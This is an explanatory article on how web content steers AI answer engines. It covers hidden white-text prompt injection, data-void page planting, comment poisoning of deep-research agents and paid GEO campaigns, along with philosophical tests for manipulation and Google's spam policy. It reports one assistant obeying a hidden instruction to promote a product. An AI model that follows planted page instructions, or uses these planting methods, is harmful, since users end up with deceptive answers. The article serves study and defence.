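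Nine assistants read the page. Only Mistral's obeyed the hidden instruction, adding the praise and the code to the end of an otherwise sensible summary that had mentioned battery problems. Claude, Grok and Kimi told the user about the instruction, and Kimi added that a page which tries to manipulate AI summaries isn't trustworthy. This is a practical argument against the proposal-software firm's white text, which is more likely to make an assistant warn a customer about the firm's website than recommend the firm.

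That is a marked improvement on 2024, but it is weak evidence that assistants now resist hidden instructions. ChatGPT, Copilot and Meta AI never fetched the page, so the test shows nothing about how they treat hidden text. Almost every other assistant had only one run, and an assistant that obeys a tenth of the time would pass a single run nine times out of ten. Alpar also made the instruction deliberately obvious, and a subtler one written into ordinary prose might have succeeded more often.

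Developers can weaken instructions hidden in web pages by training a model to give its operator and user priority over anything it reads on a page, or by marking the user's words so that the model can tell them apart from the page's text. Nestaas and colleagues considered these defences only partly effective. They also discuss splitting the search results among several models and combining their answers, which makes it harder for one bad page to control the outcome. This suits a question with a single right answer, such as who is president, but it is less clear how it would help with a choice between products, where each vendor's page is supposed to argue for something different.

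All these defences target commands, but a page can influence a model without giving any. In tests of plugins, the add-ons a chatbot uses to fetch news or book flights, Nestaas and colleagues found that wildly exaggerated descriptions got a plugin chosen even without instructing the model to choose it. They also note that a website claiming to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" is likely to do well when a shopper asks for exactly that, even if the claim is false. Matching a page to what people search for is standard SEO advice, and the researchers say they don't know where legitimate optimisation ends.

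Alpar's page also contained a trap of this kind. Its visible text claimed, without a source or evidence, that the earbuds stopped holding a charge after about three months. All eight assistants that answered from the page repeated the complaint. Claude, Grok, Kimi and DeepSeek labeled it unverified or anecdotal, while Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE presented it as fact.

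## How easily can planted content change what AI systems say?

The battery complaint on Alpar's page was an ordinary visible sentence, and it got into answers without any hidden command. Anyone who can publish a web page can make claims the same way.

In the best-known test, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a joke article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", on his own site. He recounts in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the trick took 20 minutes, and that ChatGPT and Google's AI then told people he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. The search specialist Lily Ray describes a similar test in Search Engine Journal. In January 2026 she published an AI-written article about a Google ranking update that never happened, adding that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Google's AI Overviews presented the update as fact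 within 24 hours.

Both tests used subjects that nobody else had written about. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed almost no searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, which made the topic easy to dominate.

### Questions that nobody else has answered

Researchers call a search with little or no relevant content a data void. An engine that looks up hot-dog-eating journalists finds one page and nothing that contradicts it, and the model is unlikely to have learned about the subject in training. Someone who reads only the answer may not notice that it is based on one person's website.

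*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a single page can fill such a gap. The researchers invented 56 harmless claims, checked that ChatGPT could find little about them, and published one page for each. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Another renamed two-factor authentication "dual proof login shielding". After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page turned up in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source.

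Claims attached to a recent event had the highest odds of success, about 3.6 times the average for the five types of claim. Conspiracy theories had the lowest, about 0.3 times the average. The researchers suspect that engines favour fresh pages and treat loaded questions with caution, but they didn't test either explanation. They also attached one claim to the heavily covered Epstein case, and it appeared in only one of nine answers. That is a single example, and the experiment had no matched set of well-covered topics.

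Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, came closer to a comparison. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on three topics across nine websites. Two of the topics were invented, an engineering method called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol" and an ergonomic keyboard. The third was whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, which many people had already written about. Every article contained made-up names and figures that the researchers could recognise if they appeared in an answer. The team asked ten Chinese and English-language answer engines about the topics every day for a week.

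| Topic | Engines that cited it | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only the engines that cited the topic, from the day each first cited it. Across all 1,004 answers in the week, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated an invented detail.

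Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported the result but noted that the AI tools mostly didn't pick up the other topics. That is true of this first experiment, but planting was more successful in a follow-up with ten more inventions, including a snack shop, a toy, a theme park and a late-night soymilk stall. Nine of the ten were cited at least once, and 29% of the 2,100 answers repeated an invented detail. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the engines misread its name.

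Planted articles therefore seem to do best when they are the only source, although those about the keyboard, which was also made up, did poorly. The keyboard questions were about how it compared with alternatives and whether to buy it, so pages about real keyboards probably competed with the planted ones. Liu and colleagues changed the topic, the competition and the kind of question together, so they say they cannot isolate one cause.

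Commercial questions can have gaps of this kind even in a busy market. Many people have written about the best software for writing bids, but far fewer about which product suits a twelve-person practice that needs a particular export format on a cheap plan. Some of the engine's narrower searches may therefore return only a vendor's own page or a single forum post.

### Where the page sits

Planting a page in a data void works only if the engine finds the page. Guerra and colleagues put some of their pages on a domain that was more than six years old and already had links from other sites. The planted page appeared in 56% of answers about the claims on those pages. For pages on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand, the rate was 29%. Pages on new sites that they did not submit never appeared.

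How the pages were written mattered much less. Ten of the 56 pages lacked the features that GEO guides recommend, such as statistics, source citations and an opening summary, and their success rate did not differ significantly from that of the rest. The researchers could rule out a twofold effect on the odds of success but not a smaller one.

Liu and colleagues found that six to ten of the ten websites each engine cited most often let ordinary users publish. They tried to open accounts and post on 22 such platforms. Fifteen posed only low or medium barriers to both, and most put posts online within minutes. Reddit was harder, because many communities require an established account and delete posts under strict moderation.

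They then tested how much the choice of site affects whether the engines pick up an article. For five obscure travel destinations, they wrote pairs of articles with the same structure and length but conflicting claims. They placed one article on a site that the engines often cited and the other on a site that the engines rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site surfaced first every time. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts before any engine picked one up. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts got no citations within a week.

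Germain and Ray succeeded with personal websites, so using your own site is not always a handicap. The old domain in Guerra and colleagues' experiment suggests that a website's age and existing links can matter more than who owns it, which may explain their success.

Vendors already sell this knowledge. Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique called PedoSAT. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had placed 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competition, so it is weak evidence of what a client in a crowded market would get for the money. But it shows how little a campaign can cost. A reader of Doubao's answer also had no way to tell that somebody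 had paid for the source.

### Adding a comment to a page the engines already use

In a crowded market, someone can plant content by adding it to a page that already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* on deep-research agents, AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations.

The researchers first looked at which pages the agents used. They ran 176 questions through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and logged every page retrieved. The questions fell into 11 groups, such as where to eat Mexican food in Austin, which antivirus program to choose and how to cancel a Comcast subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages came from sites that publish users' own posts, mainly Reddit. The systems kept retrieving the same pages when the wording of a question changed.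 OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set of product comparisons.

For each system and group of questions, the researchers chose the user-written page that came up most often. They invented something to promote, such as an Austin restaurant called Sol Azteca, and wrote about 13 words recommending it. Then they ran the questions again. Whenever the chosen page came up, their software added the recommendation to the short preview that the search engine returned. A report could name the invented product only if the page came up, so the success rate is a product of two probabilities:

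P(named) = P(page retrieved) × P(named, given page retrieved)

This was 30.7% of reports for Co-STORM (60.6% × 50.6%), 37.1% for STORM and 21.7% for OmniThink. The 38 to 51% figures in the paper's abstract are higher because they cover only the runs in which the page came up.

Competing sources did not protect these answers the way they protected the answer to the question about junior programmers. In the published example, Co-STORM still recommended Matt's El Rancho, a real and well-known restaurant, but added Sol Azteca as "highly recommended". A list of suggestions can include another restaurant without contradicting existing reviews of the others.

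The subject made a large difference. When the page came up, STORM always named the invented roadside-assistance service but never named the invented cryptocurrency investment. The researchers suggest that models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies. For weight-loss supplements, the agents rarely returned to the same user-written page, so an attacker had no predictable page to target.

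Adding the text to the search preview favored the attacker, because a real search engine might not show a new comment in its preview. The researchers therefore also tested full Reddit threads, putting a recommendation of about 130 words at the end of up to three threads, where it made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved. The invented product still appeared in 18 to 31% of all reports. The researchers did not test whether moderators would have removed the comment first, and all three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

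Zhang and colleagues posted nothing on the live web because they considered it unethical to pollute public information for an experiment. As a result, they could not attack OpenAI's or Google's research agents, whose searches run on the companies' own servers, and could only count what those agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, while OpenAI Deep Research cited only three such pages in 176 reports. Gemini's agent may therefore be open to the same attack. OpenAI's looks less exposed, though a page can influence an agent that reads it but doesn't cite it.

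Liu and colleagues took more risk by publishing their made-up content on real websites. They avoided health, money and politics, told all ten companies what they had found, and deleted their posts afterwards. Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol four days later, so deleting a planted page does not immediately undo its effect.

Some people are already planting comments outside of simulations. After a draft of Zhang and colleagues' paper circulated, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that spammers were targeting them in this way and changed their rules. The researchers then ran 460 questions adapted from such communities through Co-STORM, again in simulation. A compound that does not exist appeared in 10% of the reports, a lower rate than for restaurants, but the people asking these questions were deciding which substances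 to take.

One defence is to ignore sites where anybody can post. When Co-STORM did so, an automated grader's average score for its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers doubt that this score captures what was lost. In the software example, the loss could include a forum post by another small practice, which may be the most useful thing the architect could read and the least likely to come from a vendor. Filtering out odd-looking text would be worse, because the planted comments were more fluent than the real ones.

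### What reaches the reader

An AI system can cite a planted article without repeating its claims. After Perplexity first cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol articles, it linked to them in 37% of its answers but never repeated an invented detail. Grok repeated invented details in 53% of its answers. So a vendor that reports a rise in citations may have changed very little of what people read.

When an AI system does repeat a planted claim, it usually gives no warning. Guerra and colleagues found that only 27% of the 149 answers that cited or used their planted pages contained any hedge, such as a note that no other source confirmed the claim. Asking sceptically helped somewhat. ChatGPT hedged in 54% of these answers when the question expressed doubt, compared with 21% when it was neutral. But neither asking sceptically nor using a different model reliably kept the planted page out of the answer.

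Planted content had more effect when users repeated its wording. Adding two phrases from the planted page to a neutral question raised ChatGPT's rate from 29% to 39%. Marketers routinely teach customers their own terms. If the software firm coins a name for its method and architects ask about it, the firm's website may be the only source the engine finds. This is ordinary branding when the description is accurate, but the engine has no second source to check it against.

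### Flooding the web or filling gaps?

Coverage is also at issue in a dispute about Russian propaganda. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. One explanation was that the network had published so much material that it was shaping the models' answers, a tactic some call LLM grooming. Alyukov and colleagues audited several popular chatbots later that year and disagreed with this explanation. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary, the audit found that Kremlin-linked websites appeared in answers because of data voids (topics with little reliable coverage) rather than flooding.

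The two sides agree that chatbots sometimes repeat this material but disagree about why. If its volume is the cause, the false claims should also appear in answers about well-reported events, whereas if the cause is a lack of reliable coverage, they should cluster around obscure claims and unusual phrasings that reliable outlets have never addressed. The planting experiments make the second explanation plausible, since one page was often enough to change an answer when no other page competed with it. But they can't settle the question, because the researchers deliberately avoided current political controversies.

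Volume and gaps may also work together, since a network that publishes on everything will sometimes be the only one to have written about something. Liu and colleagues offer some evidence on volume alone. They posted between one and 20 articles about each of six invented devices on Sohu, a Chinese portal that engines often cite. The device with 20 articles received 128 citations, about five times as many as the 24 for the device with one article. But each device was a separate topic and its articles were posted at a different time, so something other than volume may explain part of the difference. The 40 ignored posts on WordPress also suggest that volume achieves little on a site the engines don't use.

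If gaps are the main problem, reliable publishers can help by filling them, but a denial may not be enough. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* describes a December 2025 test by Ahrefs, an SEO software company. Ahrefs invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei, spread conflicting stories about it online, and asked eight AI platforms 56 questions. Almost all the platforms used the stories from other websites, even though an official FAQ explicitly denied the stories.

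Roger Montti, a writer for Search Engine Journal, argued that Ahrefs had missed the real significance of its findings. One reason for caution about the findings is that an invented company, unlike a real software firm, has no customers, press coverage or history that would give an engine reason to favour its website over a stranger's post. Even so, a bare denial does little to help an engine answer a detailed question. If a forum post wrongly claims that a firm's cheaper plan can't export drawings, the firm will probably do better to publish exactly what each plan exports than to just deny the rumour.

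## What separates persuasion from manipulation when the reader is a machine?

A clear price list and a line of white text can both get the proposal-software firm mentioned in a model's answer, so a changed answer doesn't show that anyone manipulated the model. Philosophers have the same difficulty with people, who also change their minds for good and bad reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, with a major revision in March 2026) surveys how philosophers have tried to define manipulation. Most contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and with coercion, which leaves no reasonable alternative. They disagree about what manipulation is, and nearly all of them had human targets in mind.

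### What manipulation means between people

One view is that manipulation bypasses reason. The standard example is a subliminal advertisement that is supposed to make people buy a drink without thinking. Taken literally, this definition leaves out guilt trips and exaggerated sales pitches, which work through the target's own thinking. A looser reading covers any non-rational influence, but then dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation. The view is even harder to apply to a language model, which processes hidden white text and a price list with the same calculations. The closest equivalent to bypassing reason is a hidden command that changes how the engine compares products without adding evidence, when the operator built it to compare them on evidence.

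*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. White text fits this definition well. But some manipulation is open. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) repeats an example in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She cancels the trip even though the pressure is obvious.

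Klenk also objects that this definition makes manipulation depend on whether the target finds out. Claude, Grok and Kimi noticed the hidden instruction on Alpar's page, so by this definition the page did not manipulate them, although it did manipulate Mistral's assistant. Counting attempts as manipulation would fix that problem, but the definition would still exclude the open guilt trip. An assistant that helps with marketing has to judge the attempt anyway, because it decides whether to write the text before anyone knows if it will work.

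A third account treats manipulation as trickery. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines it as getting someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A product page that buries a drawback is manipulative under the attention standard, even if it states nothing false. This account applies to machines fairly easily, because we can check whether a model's answer contains a falsehood or gives weight to something irrelevant without settling whether the model has beliefs.

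Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Their examples include nagging, peer pressure and a doctor whose displeasure makes a patient agree to take a drug. A web page can't threaten a model with the loss of a friendship. The nearest marketing equivalent to such pressure may be publishing the same claim in twenty places, but that is also a form of trickery because it works by looking like independent agreement.

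Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator M acts on a target S under two conditions:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something, by some method.
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

This definition fits Jin and colleagues' fake air-fryer review very well, because the program that tuned the review for rank did not check whether it contained a real reason to buy. But the definition may also cover Bagga and colleagues' optimiser, which selected prompts by rank and still ended up with prompts for accurate, readable descriptions. Klenk can accept this result, because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral description and thinks it is often permissible, for example with small children. When manipulation is wrong is then a separate question.

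### Who is the victim?

A pilot who manipulates an aircraft's controls does not wrong the aircraft. If an answer engine is a machine in the same sense, the wrong in manipulating it must be done to someone else.

The architect who asked for software is the most likely victim. She may pay for a product that doesn't export what she needs. Susser and colleagues consider such economic losses less serious than the harm to autonomy, a person's ability to make her own decisions. If the white text happens to promote a product that suits her, she loses no money, but she believes she followed a comparison of the evidence when she actually followed the vendor's instruction. Most philosophers accept that manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits its target.

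The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that helps to identify the wrong in fooling a machine. A man who wants a hospital bed fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The officer takes him to a psychiatrist, who sees through the act but has to admit him under the hospital's rules. The man has deceived the officer and exploited the rules that bind the psychiatrist. A vendor that fools an answer engine uses it much as the man used the officer, to carry a false report to someone else. The architect is in a worse position than the psychiatrist because she doesn't know the report is false.

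Competitors can lose customers too. That is ordinary competition when a rival's page is clearer or more informative, but they have a complaint when the rival takes their place with an invented review or a command telling the AI to leave them out. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is only wrong because it infringes some independent right. On that view, an assistant should look for the right at stake, such as the architect's right not to be deceived, and doesn't need to decide whether to call it "manipulation".

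The engine's operator also has a claim, since it decides whose instructions its system should follow and loses users if the answers are bad. English law once had trouble recognising the deception of a machine. *The Fraud Act 2006*, an article about the statute of that name, cites a 2004 case for the view that a ticket machine has no mind and so nobody can deceive it. The Act avoids the problem by covering false statements submitted to a machine. Still, the operator's wishes can't settle every case. An operator might prefer that nobody tune pages for its engine, but that wouldn't make it wrong to publish a clearer price list.

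### Could it wrong the model itself?

Many people would say that only the effects on humans count. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, quotes an article on abusive messages to companion chatbots as saying that "nothing you do can actually 'harm' them". People also act as though machines matter less. The Conversation's *You could lie to a health chatbot* describes an experiment in which participants could earn more by reporting more heads from their coin tosses, and they cheated three times as often when they reported to a machine. This shows that people are more tempted to cheat when reporting to a machine, but it doesn't make the cheating acceptable, because whoever paid for the extra heads lost the same amount either way.

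On the strongest rival view, an AI system could be wronged even if it felt nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person is someone with the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good, roughly an idea of what makes a life worthwhile. They argue that a system without feelings could in principle have both capacities. It would then be a person with claims of its own, and lying to it could wrong it directly, even if every human involved benefited.

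Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think today's systems qualify, and they expect developers would have to build the two capacities deliberately. They also think personhood requires persistence over time, which makes a model that runs for a few minutes a doubtful candidate. An answer engine that compares three software products and stops is an even weaker candidate.

A more cautious argument appeals to uncertainty about whether models are conscious. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) endorses no probability that they are, but it reports the philosopher Jonathan Birch's proposal that precautions should be proportionate to that probability. Its example of an easy precaution is Anthropic letting some models end persistently abusive conversations. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that exchanges between AI systems may come to make up most of a model's interactions, so if models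 have welfare, how other models treat them could matter a great deal. Writing text to deceive another model would be a small part of that treatment.

Even advocates of honesty towards AI systems don't call for a general ban on lying to them. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that developers commit to honesty in a defined set of situations, so that humans and AI systems can make credible agreements. For systems in public use, it suggests that companies make clear to the model that its users may not be trustworthy.

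The two views disagree when a lie to the model helps every human involved. Suppose an engine keeps quoting a discontinued plan, and the firm gets it to stop by falsely telling it that a court has withdrawn the old page. If the engine then gives the right price and never mentions the court, someone who counts only human effects has little to object to, but someone who regards the model as a person would still object to the lie. Such cases are rare in marketing, where the text is meant to reach people through the model's answer. For now, the human effects are enough to settle nearly every request, so a precaution on the model's behalf would seldom change the outcome.

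### Can intent draw the line?

AI research has no settled definition either. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing a person by exploiting weaknesses in human judgement, while *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also counts shifts in a model's opinions. Neither definition was written for marketing, but *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that was. It holds that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than mechanism, and defines a GEO attack as the malicious use of a GEO method to get a page cited and influence the answer. Under this definition, a page can be part of an attack even if it contains no falsehood or instruction.

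But their benchmark doesn't measure intent. For each of 100 questions, a search service returned ten web pages, and seven GEO methods each rewrote one of them. The methods included Aggarwal and colleagues' original techniques and AutoGEO. The benchmark counted every rewritten page as an attack and every unedited page as benign. No page had a malicious author, and none of the benign pages had been honestly optimised.

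The defence, GEO Defender, has two parts. The first is a small model that ranks the pages before the answering model reads them. Li and colleagues trained it to rank a rewritten page below both its original and another relevant page. The second is a list of written rules about which sources to trust. A model drafted these rules by comparing earlier successes and failures, and the answering model reads them along with the pages.

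| Measure, averaged over five models | No defence | Warning in the prompt | GEO Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers citing the rewritten page | 50.32% | 46.98% | 6.20% |
| Citations of unedited pages, relative to answers before the rewriting | 87.80% | 83.31% | 94.12% |

GEO Defender is therefore very good at recognising pages that a GEO method has rewritten, and it also worked on four methods absent from its training. The results don't show that it can tell malicious from honest optimisation. If the software firm used one of these methods to move its prices and file formats to the top of the page, GEO Defender would probably demote that page too. Li and colleagues describe the rewrites as faithful to the originals, so an engine could demote a page that is just as accurate as the one that replaces it.

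It is also unclear how much the "attacks" achieved. Without the defence, 345 of the 616 rewritten test pages, or 56%, reached the top five of ten, where chance would put half of them. The paper gives no citation rate for the same pages before rewriting, so the 50.32% doesn't show how many citations the rewriting added. A model judge rated the defended answers about as good as answers from the original pages, with an average change of −0.01 on a scale from −2 to 2. So the defence did little harm to quality on average, but the paper didn't test whether the rewritten pages had made answers worse before the defence was applied.

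A filter for odd-looking text fared badly. It flagged 15 of the 616 rewritten pages, or 2.4%, and 4.55% of the unedited ones.

Intent is a poor guide for an assistant too, because an owner who wants clearer prices and one who wants invented customers both hope to be recommended. Sometimes a client reveals more, for instance by asking for reviews that readers will mistake for real ones, and the assistant should take that into account. But people can also do harm without malice. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate another person by trying to get them to do something while being reckless about the means. A company that installs a ready-made "Summarize with AI" button without reading the instruction inside it could fit that description.

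### Five tests

Another philosopher, Anne Barnhill, suggests that for practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying what people object to and asking whether it is a problem. An assistant can do this for marketing aimed at AI systems by asking five questions. Is the content true? Can human readers see it? Is its origin represented honestly? Does it inform the machine rather than instruct it? Would the target system's users accept it if they knew about it?

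Truth matters because the architect acts on the answer and may never open the page behind it. This test rightly rules out an invented figure for hours saved. But if the assistant checks only one sentence at a time, "exports to all major formats" would pass even without the footnote about the expensive plan. The assistant therefore has to check the overall impression too, including whether the page omits any fact that would change a buyer's choice.

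When text is visible, a customer can complain about a false claim on the firm's website and a rival can answer it, but neither will notice white text on a white background. Yet plenty of hidden material is harmless. Product pages often include machine-readable labels for price and availability, and image descriptions for screen readers, which most visitors never see. It is therefore more useful to check whether hidden material matches what visitors see. A machine-readable price that is lower than the displayed price fails that test. Visible material can also mislead. If the firm publishes "The Ten Best Proposal Tools for Architects" on its own blog and ranks itself first, anyone can read the list, but an engine may repeat the ranking without mentioning who wrote it.

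Who makes a claim affects how much weight it deserves. A customer's praise is useful evidence because she has used the product and usually gains nothing from recommending it. If the firm invents an architect and has her praise a feature that really exists, everything she tells readers about the software may be true, but no customer's experience supports the praise. The truth test can miss this if it looks only at claims about the product. Requiring real names would be too strict, though, because what matters is whether the reader would be wrong about the author's experience or stake in the product. A junior architect may have good reason to review her employer's software under a pseudonym, and a founder who signs a post that an assistant drafted isn't deceiving anyone about who stands behind it.

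Informing and instructing differ in who controls the answer. An engine can check the statement "the basic plan costs $40 a month" against other evidence. A marketer who writes "always recommend this product" gives the engine nothing to check, and tries to take over a decision that belongs to the user and the operator. The white text and the button that plants a note in an assistant's memory both fail this test. But some instructions to machines are benign. Many sites publish a file asking crawlers to stay away from certain pages, and some hidden instructions exist only to catch peer reviewers who use AI.

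The test also misses attempts to steer a model without a command. The footnote in Nestaas and colleagues' experiment, which claimed to be the only reliable source, was phrased as a statement of fact, and the fake air-fryer review contained no instruction either. Grammar is therefore only a first clue, and an assistant should also ask whether the text gives the engine anything true and relevant to the user's question.

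The last test is whether the architect would object if she knew what the firm had done. The political theorist Robert Goodin used a similar question to identify manipulation, asking whether the influence goes against the presumed will of the people subject to it. Machine-readable prices pass easily because they help her, but an instruction to save the firm as a trusted source in her assistant's memory does not pass.

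Nobody asks her, though, and a vendor will tend to guess in its own favour. Some users might dislike any page written with AI systems in mind, even an accurate price list. Others might not care that a vendor had told the engine to leave out a rival, as long as they got a decent product, but the rival would still have a fair complaint. The test works better when the assistant imagines someone who depends on the engine's answer and understands ordinary marketing, and considers competitors separately.

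### Which tests do most of the work?

We can settle most cases by asking whether the text is true, including the overall impression it gives, whether it is honest about its origin, and whether it informs the machine or instructs it. The white text fails because it is an instruction. The invented architect is dishonest about origin, and the missing footnote about the expensive plan leaves a false impression. The firm's "ten best" list is also misleading if nobody compared the ten products, because the title implies that somebody did.

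Hidden text is a warning sign of manipulation, but it isn't proof. If a client wants text that people can't see, the assistant should find out why, since the text may be meant for screen readers. When hidden text is harmful, it usually contains a falsehood or an instruction that another test would catch.

Asking whether users would accept a campaign if they knew how it worked is most useful when each part of the campaign looks fine on its own. Suppose the firm asks only its happiest customers for reviews. Each review is true, visible and signed by a real customer, and none contains instructions for a machine. An architect who learned how the firm had chosen the reviewers would still reasonably feel misled.

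An assistant can also apply these tests with the information it has. It can see from the request whether the client wants a hidden command or a made-up customer. It usually can't verify a figure for hours saved, but it can ask where the figure came from or leave a blank for the client to fill in. An answer engine has less information, because it receives only the finished page and has no client to ask.

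## What do search engines and the law already forbid?

The proposal-software firm's white text would break a rule that Google wrote long before people asked chatbots to recommend software. Its invented architect would conflict with the law on fake reviews. It is harder to tell how these rules apply to other requests, because their drafters were mostly thinking of ranked links and human readers.

### How SEO became an accepted trade

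Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, so some site owners repeated popular search terms dozens of times, often in text the same colour as the background. In the late 1990s Google began treating a link from one website to another as a kind of recommendation, and people soon began buying and selling links.

Search engines couldn't ban all optimisation because they needed site owners to write clear titles and let crawlers in, and most of this helped visitors too. By 2008 Google was publishing its own beginner's guide to SEO. But it was much less tolerant of sites that showed its crawler and visitors different content. In 2006 it removed BMW's German website from its results because the site fed search engines pages full of keywords that visitors never saw.

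Bought links took longer to control. Google began with manual penalties, as PPC Land (2026) recounts, and in 2012 released Penguin, an update that could detect unnatural link patterns on a large scale. In December 2022, Google fully extended SpamBrain, its automated spam detector, to link spam.

### What Google's spam policy covers

Google now defines spam as techniques that "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently". Because of the "or", a page can count as spam even if it misleads no human reader. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results.

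The clause on hidden text covers content placed on a page solely to manipulate search engines, where visitors can't easily see it. Examples include white text on a white background and text positioned off-screen, which is how Alpar hid his instructions about the earbuds. Google allows tabs that open when a visitor clicks, slideshows, pop-up explanations, and text that only screen readers can access, if it is there to help the people using them. The firm could therefore put a long list of file formats in a tab without breaking this rule.

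Cloaking means showing search engines and visitors different content in order to manipulate rankings and mislead users. By that definition, a plain-text copy of a page for AI crawlers should be acceptable if it matches what visitors see. But PPC Land reports that Google and Bing informally warned in February 2026 that separate pages for AI crawlers count as cloaking. An assistant should mention that warning to a client who wants such pages.

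Google's link rules forbid paying for a link to improve a page's ranking, and they count a free product as payment if the recipient has to write about it and include a link. If the software firm gives an architecture blogger a free licence on those terms, the link is spam unless the blogger marks it in the page's code as "sponsored" or "nofollow", which tells Google not to give it ranking credit. Google accepts paid links marked this way as a normal part of advertising. Readers don't see these marks, though, so the blogger can follow Google's rules without telling readers about the free licence.

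Two other clauses apply to work that an assistant can do very quickly. One forbids producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little value for users, whether a person or a machine writes them. The other forbids doorway pages, such as near-identical pages for different cities that all lead to the same place. Publishing one good comparison of bid-writing tools breaks neither rule, but publishing four hundred copies with a different town in each title probably breaks both.

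### What changed in May 2026

Until 15 May 2026, Google's definition of spam covered only attempts to deceive users or manipulate its systems "into ranking content highly". The new definition, which Schwartz quotes alongside the old one in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, refers to featuring content prominently and gives two examples: ranking content highly and "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

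According to PPC Land, the update applied existing rules to AI answers and introduced no new ones. It added no practices to Google's list, but it did somewhat widen the general definition of spam, since an AI answer can name a company without ranking any of its pages. Google also reserves the right to act against spam that isn't on the list. The policy never mentions prompt injection by name, but its clause on hidden text covers hidden instructions. A visible instruction would have to fall under the general definition.

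Google did not define "manipulate". The word can't cover every attempt to influence an AI answer, because Google published its guide to optimising for those answers at the same time.

The update also left unclear whether paid mentions are allowed. PPC Land lists "inauthentic mentions" among the forbidden practices, and reports that Lily Ray asked whether the rule covers companies that pay for mentions or trade them. But the passage it quotes comes from the optimisation guide, which only calls seeking such mentions less helpful than it might seem. The spam policy has no clause on them, which is a large gap for GEO. If the software firm pays a trade magazine to include it in an article with no link, the clause on bought links doesn't apply, and only the policy's general definition could.

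The policy also applies only to Google Search, not to ChatGPT's answers or to notes that a button plants in Copilot's memory. Even within Search, adding a sentence to the policy doesn't give Google a way to detect violations. In May 2025, a year before the update, marketers were already reporting that AI Overviews cited lists of "the best" products in which the companies that published them ranked themselves first.

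### Does Google write the rules for its own benefit?

Google sells advertising next to the results it polices. If it demotes a business for buying a link from a magazine, the business can still buy a place on the same results page from Google. Google alone decides what counts as manipulation, and some of its rules protect Google more obviously than they protect searchers. One rule forbids automated queries without permission, including those that check rankings. GEO vendors may break it by repeatedly querying Google's AI features to track their clients, and so may researchers testing the quality of the answers.

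This objection has gone furthest over the site reputation policy, which applies when a website publishes someone else's content mainly because the site already ranks well. In one of Google's examples, a medical website hosts a third party's page about the "best casinos". The policy doesn't cover forums, opinion columns, or advertorials meant for a publication's own readers. Renting out space in this way brings publishers money that their journalism may not, but Google sees the casino page as benefiting from a reputation that the medical website built.

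The European Commission opened an investigation into the policy on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts special duties on the largest online platforms. It was concerned that Google was demoting news publishers' pages for carrying commercial partners' content, and so cutting off a legitimate source of income. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

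Outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), a human reviewer at Google can penalise such pages. Within the area, Google may now rank that part of the site separately instead, so that casino pages compete with other casino pages and no longer benefit from the medical site's standing. Google is also lifting earlier penalties there and offering publishers outside mediation.

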